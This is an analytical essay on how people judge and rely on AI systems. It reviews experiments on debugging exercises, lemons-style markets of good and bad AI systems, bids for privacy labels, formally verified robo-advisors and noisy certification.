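Professional testers look for faults deliberately, and it seems plausible that ordinary users would rely on a system more sensibly if they did the same. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested this idea with 234 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews came from guests or from people who had never stayed at the hotel. An AI system classified each review and highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the result. Nobody told the participants how accurate the system was.

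Most groups first completed a debugging exercise with eight reviews. For each one, participants said whether the AI's verdict was right and corrected any misleading highlights. For example, the system had marked "hotel" as a sign of deception, although the word is usually neutral. Participants then learned whether the verdict had been correct and which highlights they had missed. A control group skipped the exercise.

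The researchers expected the exercise to help people judge the system's performance and rely on it more appropriately, but it did neither. People relied on the system less afterwards, and those who saw its weaknesses early in the exercise underestimated its performance. He and colleagues suggest that people's inflated opinion of their own competence may have made this worse.

The choice of reviews offers another explanation. To show both strengths and weaknesses, the researchers had selected four reviews on which the AI was right and four on which it was wrong. This made the sample misleading, because a participant who took the eight reviews as typical would reasonably have concluded that the system was no better than chance.

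People who deliberately try to trip up a chatbot can also underestimate how accurate it is in ordinary use. Suppose the traveller's app is right about 95 per cent of common dishes and 60 per cent of rare regional ones, and nine in ten of the dishes she will meet are common. Its accuracy on her trip would be 91.5 per cent, but if half of her test dishes are rare, she should expect a test score of 77.5 per cent. She can correct for this by scoring the two kinds separately and giving the score for common dishes nine times the weight. Testing rare dishes is still useful because it helps her learn when to ask the waiter.

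The opposite mistake is to judge a system only by its most impressive work. Mollick began his account by asking Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing he could share with readers, and he thought the resulting video was about as good as a human expert's. A request like that shows what a model can do at its best, but a customer also needs to know how well it does routine work.

### What users can check and what they cannot

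People's own tests work best for qualities that show up in nearly every answer, such as tone, length, speed and fit with a particular job. If half of a chatbot's answers are too long for a user's taste, five trials have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one. These qualities also depend on what the user wants, so she is the best judge of them, and no label issuer could certify, for example, that an assistant's emails sound like her.

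Her tests can also reveal frequent factual errors, provided that she can recognise them. If she notices only half of the mistakes, a system that is right 80 per cent of the time will seem right 90 per cent of the time, and its chance of an apparently perfect score on ten trials will rise from 11 to 35 per cent.

Most individuals can't run enough trials to detect rare failures, and unfair treatment is hard to detect for a similar reason. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good applicants from one group and 15 per cent from another. A tester who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level needs nearly 700 good applicants from each group. An applicant has only one CV and one result. If the system lets her, she could submit the same CV under different names, which might reveal a large effect of the name. It would not reveal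 a bias against career breaks unless she thought to vary those too.

Security is also difficult to test, because an attacker searches for an unusual input that makes a system reveal private data or ignore its instructions, and a user's ordinary requests may never resemble it. A thousand normal conversations are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is secure. Specialists can test a system by attacking it, but most users lack the skill to do this, and many lack permission.

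More trials do not help users learn how a company handles their data, because the system's answers do not depend on what the company does with the data afterwards. The traveller will not learn whether the provider keeps or sells her photographs, however many menus she translates. Finding out requires access to the company's servers, contracts and staff, which an auditor may get but a customer will not.

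## Experiments with money at stake: adopting AI systems and investing through them

A privacy label may be the best evidence the traveller can get about what happens to her photographs. Rating a labelled app 5 out of 7 costs her nothing, but paying extra for the app would show how much the label is worth to her. Economists and computer scientists have begun to run experiments in which such choices cost participants money.

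### The market for lemons

*A Market for Lemons?* (2024) recounts how the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars in 1970 to show that buyers' ignorance can ruin a market. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. The same can happen with AI. Suppose a good app is worth £20 a year to each user and costs £12 to run, while a bad one is worth £5 and costs £2. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, which is £12.50 if half the apps are bad. At that price, the provider of a good app makes 50 pence per user and the provider of a bad one makes £10.50.

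Such profits attract more bad providers. Once 60 per cent of the apps are bad, the average value is £11, and good providers leave because they would lose money. Only bad apps remain, and the price falls to £5. Many buyers would have paid £15 for a good app, and good providers would have accepted that price, but these sales never happen.

Dealers' guarantees help prevent this with used cars. A label could do the same for AI systems if it is harder for bad providers to get than for good ones, as signalling theory requires.

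### A simulated market of good and bad AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how buyers behave in such a market. They recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin mark was cancerous, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned them 30 coins, worth about 10 pence, whether it came from them or the AI. By delegating, they gave up their own chance of being right, which the researchers put at 55 per cent.

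Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent, so following a bad system was far worse than tossing a coin. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Participants learned after each decision whether the answer was correct, but the systems then changed, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy in an earlier test, which was about 65 or 90 per cent. All the good systems had the higher figure, but so did a third of the bad ones, which generalised poorly. Each of these six groups had 50 people. Another 30 people, in a market with nine bad systems, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the one good system with certainty.

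The higher figure was three times as common among good systems as among bad ones, the same ratio as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. The chance that a system with the higher figure was good therefore depended on how many of the ten systems were bad. With three bad systems, eight of the ten had the higher figure, and seven of those were good. With nine bad systems, four had it, and only one of those was good. In that case, a system labelled as 90 per cent accurate had only a 34 per cent chance of answering correctly.

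| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system picked at random is right | Chance that a system with the higher figure is right | Decisions delegated, with and without figures combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 33% |

Someone who is right 55 per cent of the time should always delegate in the first market and never in the third. In the second, they should delegate only if they can see the accuracy figures. Participants delegated less when there were more bad systems, but they adjusted much too little.

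The accuracy figures had no clear effect on how often people delegated. In the middle market, people who saw the figures should always have delegated and people who didn't should never have, so the 48 per cent delegation rate is further from the benchmark than it looks. The data do not rule out a moderate effect. With three bad systems, the estimated odds of delegating were 1.8 times as high when people saw the figures, but this difference could be due to chance.

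The figures did help people choose between systems. Participants who saw them picked fewer bad systems in all three markets. Over ten decisions, they earned 36 more coins than participants who didn't see them when three systems were bad, and 24 more when six were. These gains amount to about one extra correct answer. With nine bad systems, the gain was only 8 coins and could be due to chance.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues write that the figures helped enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems, but their analysis of earnings shows a smaller benefit. Going from three to six bad systems cost participants without the figures about 39 coins per ten decisions, and the figures recovered about 25 of those. The researchers also report that, with nine bad systems, people picked bad ones 55 percentage points too often. This cannot be measured against perfect use of the figures, because even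 a perfect user would have picked a bad system 75 per cent of the time, so the excess could be at most 25 points.

### Too little learning and too little delegation

Participants learned surprisingly little from thirty rounds of feedback. Those without accuracy figures overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates barely improved. This is partly because people learn about the systems only by delegating, so someone who answers every question herself learns only how good she is.

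The group that could identify the good system delegated only 58 per cent of its decisions. These participants would have earned an average of 147 more coins, or about 49 pence, if they had always delegated. If they nearly always chose the good system when they delegated, their own answers must have been right only about half the time.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI. Overconfidence is plausible, since people who overrated themselves also relied too little on AI in the logic experiment by He and colleagues. But 49 pence is also little to give up for the satisfaction of judging hotel reviews oneself. A bank that lost money on every wrong loan decision might delegate more, or it might insist on human control because somebody has to answer for the losses.

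### Bids for a privacy label

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, asked 610 people to bid for a label. Participants first chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and one personalised by AI worth 35, with 50 coins equal to a dollar. To get the personalised basket, they had to share either demographic details or data about their preferences. If this information leaked, a seller's algorithm would charge them 30 coins more in a later purchase. A comparison group risked the same surcharge, but a lottery determined who paid it.

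When participants knew that the risk was 30 per cent, about half chose personalisation, whether the risk came from a data leak or a lottery. When they knew only that the risk was between 10 and 50 per cent, 56 per cent of the lottery group chose personalisation, compared with 42 per cent when preference data could leak and 34 per cent when demographic data could. Concern about privacy therefore reduced the use of AI only when participants did not know the exact risk. This supports labels that give a specific figure for a risk, if it can be measured.

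Participants then bid between 0 and 30 coins for a label guaranteeing that a new AI system would not leak their data. A computer drew a random price in the same range, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price. The best strategy is for participants to bid what the label is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they buy it but not the price. No bid above 15 coins made financial sense, since personalisation was worth only 15 coins more than the standard basket.

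The average bid was close to 15 coins, or 30 cents. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues conclude that people are willing to pay for labels, but 15 is also the midpoint of the permitted range, so guessing would have produced a similar average. Bids were about as high in the lottery group, where people were paying to avoid a random surcharge, so much of the demand was for insurance against a loss rather than for privacy.

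Some participants were not guessing, however. People who had chosen personalisation bid 17.7 coins on average, against 13.6 for the others, although theory predicted that they would bid less than the others. Participants raised their bids by about three coins after learning that their data had leaked, while those who had lost the lottery did not raise theirs.

In the second round, 80 per cent of people with the label chose personalisation, compared with 43 per cent of those without it. This gap overstates the label's effect, because people who already liked personalisation bid more and so were more likely to get the label. Comparing people who made the same bid would give a fairer estimate, because chance alone decided which of them got the label. A fifth of the label's owners still took the basket worth 20 coins when they could have had 35 without risk.

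### Did formal verification change how much people invested?

The robo-advisor study by Tausch and colleagues seems to be a clear case of trust and behaviour diverging. Its title raises the possibility that formal verification is irrelevant to users' trust, "yet decisive for investment behavior". The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to say how much of it they would let an adviser invest. The adviser was either a certified human or an AI system with no quality mark, certification from the German testing organisation TÜV, or a mathematical proof that it followed clients' preferences.

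| Adviser | Mean investment | Median | Most common amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no quality mark | €51,673 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | €54,454 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | €56,020 | €65,000 | €80,000 |
| Human, certified | €59,696 | €62,500 | €50,000 |

The results do not support the contrast in the title. The differences between the three AI advisers could easily be due to chance, whether the researchers compared average amounts (p = 0.54) or ranks (p = 0.42). The median for the verified system is €15,000 higher, but participants favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few people choosing a different round sum can move the median substantially.

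Verification may still have had a modest effect. The amounts invested varied so much that the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about €3,000 in the average investment to an increase of about €12,000. The quality marks had no detectable effect on trust either. People who trusted their adviser more did invest more, and trust explained about a quarter of the variation in the amounts.

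Participants in the study received a flat fee of about €3 regardless of how they invested, so the sum they chose was closer to another questionnaire answer than to behaviour in the usual sense. Tausch and colleagues regard the lack of real stakes as a problem and plan another experiment with incentives. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) cites a frequent finding that people give fairly similar answers about what they would pay whether or not they actually have to, but handing imaginary savings to an adviser is a different decision from naming a price for a product.

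The wording may also have weakened the marks' effect. Participants were told that certification did not ensure that the certified system worked correctly, and that proof did not ensure proper working standards for the verified one. This gave them a reason to discount both marks. The only clear difference between the AI advisers was that people felt they understood the verified system better than the one with no mark.

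Participants then read that their investments had either gained 10 per cent or lost 3 per cent a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, even though the text partly attributed the results to the market. This difference was far larger than the effect of a certificate or a proof.

### When ratings and choices part ways

Tausch and colleagues suggest that a seal might influence behaviour without people being aware of it. Their data give little support for this, because neither trust nor investment changed detectably. In the simulated market, the accuracy figures had no clear effect on how often people used AI, but they did affect which systems people chose. This suggests a simpler way for a label to work without people feeling more trust, and a questionnaire about trust in AI could have missed this benefit.

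Small differences in trust can also decide a choice. If the traveller's trust in two similar apps is 60 and 61 out of 100, and the extra point comes from a label, she may pick the labelled app every time. A survey that showed each app to a separate group would need thousands of people to detect a one-point difference. But if only one app covers the language on the menu, even a 20-point difference may not change what she does.

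Ratings can also reveal feelings that do not affect a choice. In the privacy experiment, people reported feeling more betrayed by a data leak than by a lost lottery, whether or not they knew the exact risk. Yet the threat of a leak reduced their use of AI only when the risk was vague. With a known risk, the financial benefit of personalisation may have outweighed the discomfort, which a company would miss if it looked only at sales.

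Choices are also an imperfect measure of trust. The people who turned down a system that was right 90 per cent of the time may have trusted it but preferred to answer for themselves. To find out whether a label helps, researchers need to record trust, choices and correct answers in the same experiment, and to ask people about their trust in the particular system as well as in AI in general.

Data on real purchases show that buyers consider more than a performance score. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied paid use of language models through two online services. Open-source models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with the same measured intelligence, but handled less than 30 per cent of the text. Buyers may value qualities that the scores leave out, such as speed or support, or they may doubt the scores, and sales figures alone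 cannot show which explanation is right.

### Sellers, prices and labels that can be wrong

The simulated market tested only the buyers' half of Akerlof's argument. It had no real sellers and its prices were fixed, so good providers could not leave and bad ones could not multiply. Every system's accuracy was also shown whenever the rules required it, whereas providers in a voluntary scheme could leave out a low figure.

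Both experiments also gave participants more dependable information than most real labels provide. The accuracy figures were true test results, even where the test predicted performance on the task poorly, and participants knew how often bad systems scored well. The privacy label was perfectly accurate, so Erlei, Abbas and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a verified label could achieve.

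A laboratory market for ordinary goods suggests that sellers may not want accurate labels. In *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, Shapiro and Vu (2025) had pairs of sellers compete on price, with certificates that were either always accurate or sometimes wrong. Sellers generally earned more when the certificates could be wrong, especially when their products were similar in quality.

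This is because accurate certificates let buyers see when two products are equally good, and the sellers then have to undercut each other. If two translation apps are both 90 per cent accurate but an inaccurate test rates them at 95 and 85, the first app's seller can charge more. Shapiro and Vu show that this advantage should not outweigh the loss of information if buyers care only about average quality, but it can if buyers particularly dislike getting less than they expected. An AI industry that pays for its own labels could therefore profit from leaving some errors in them.
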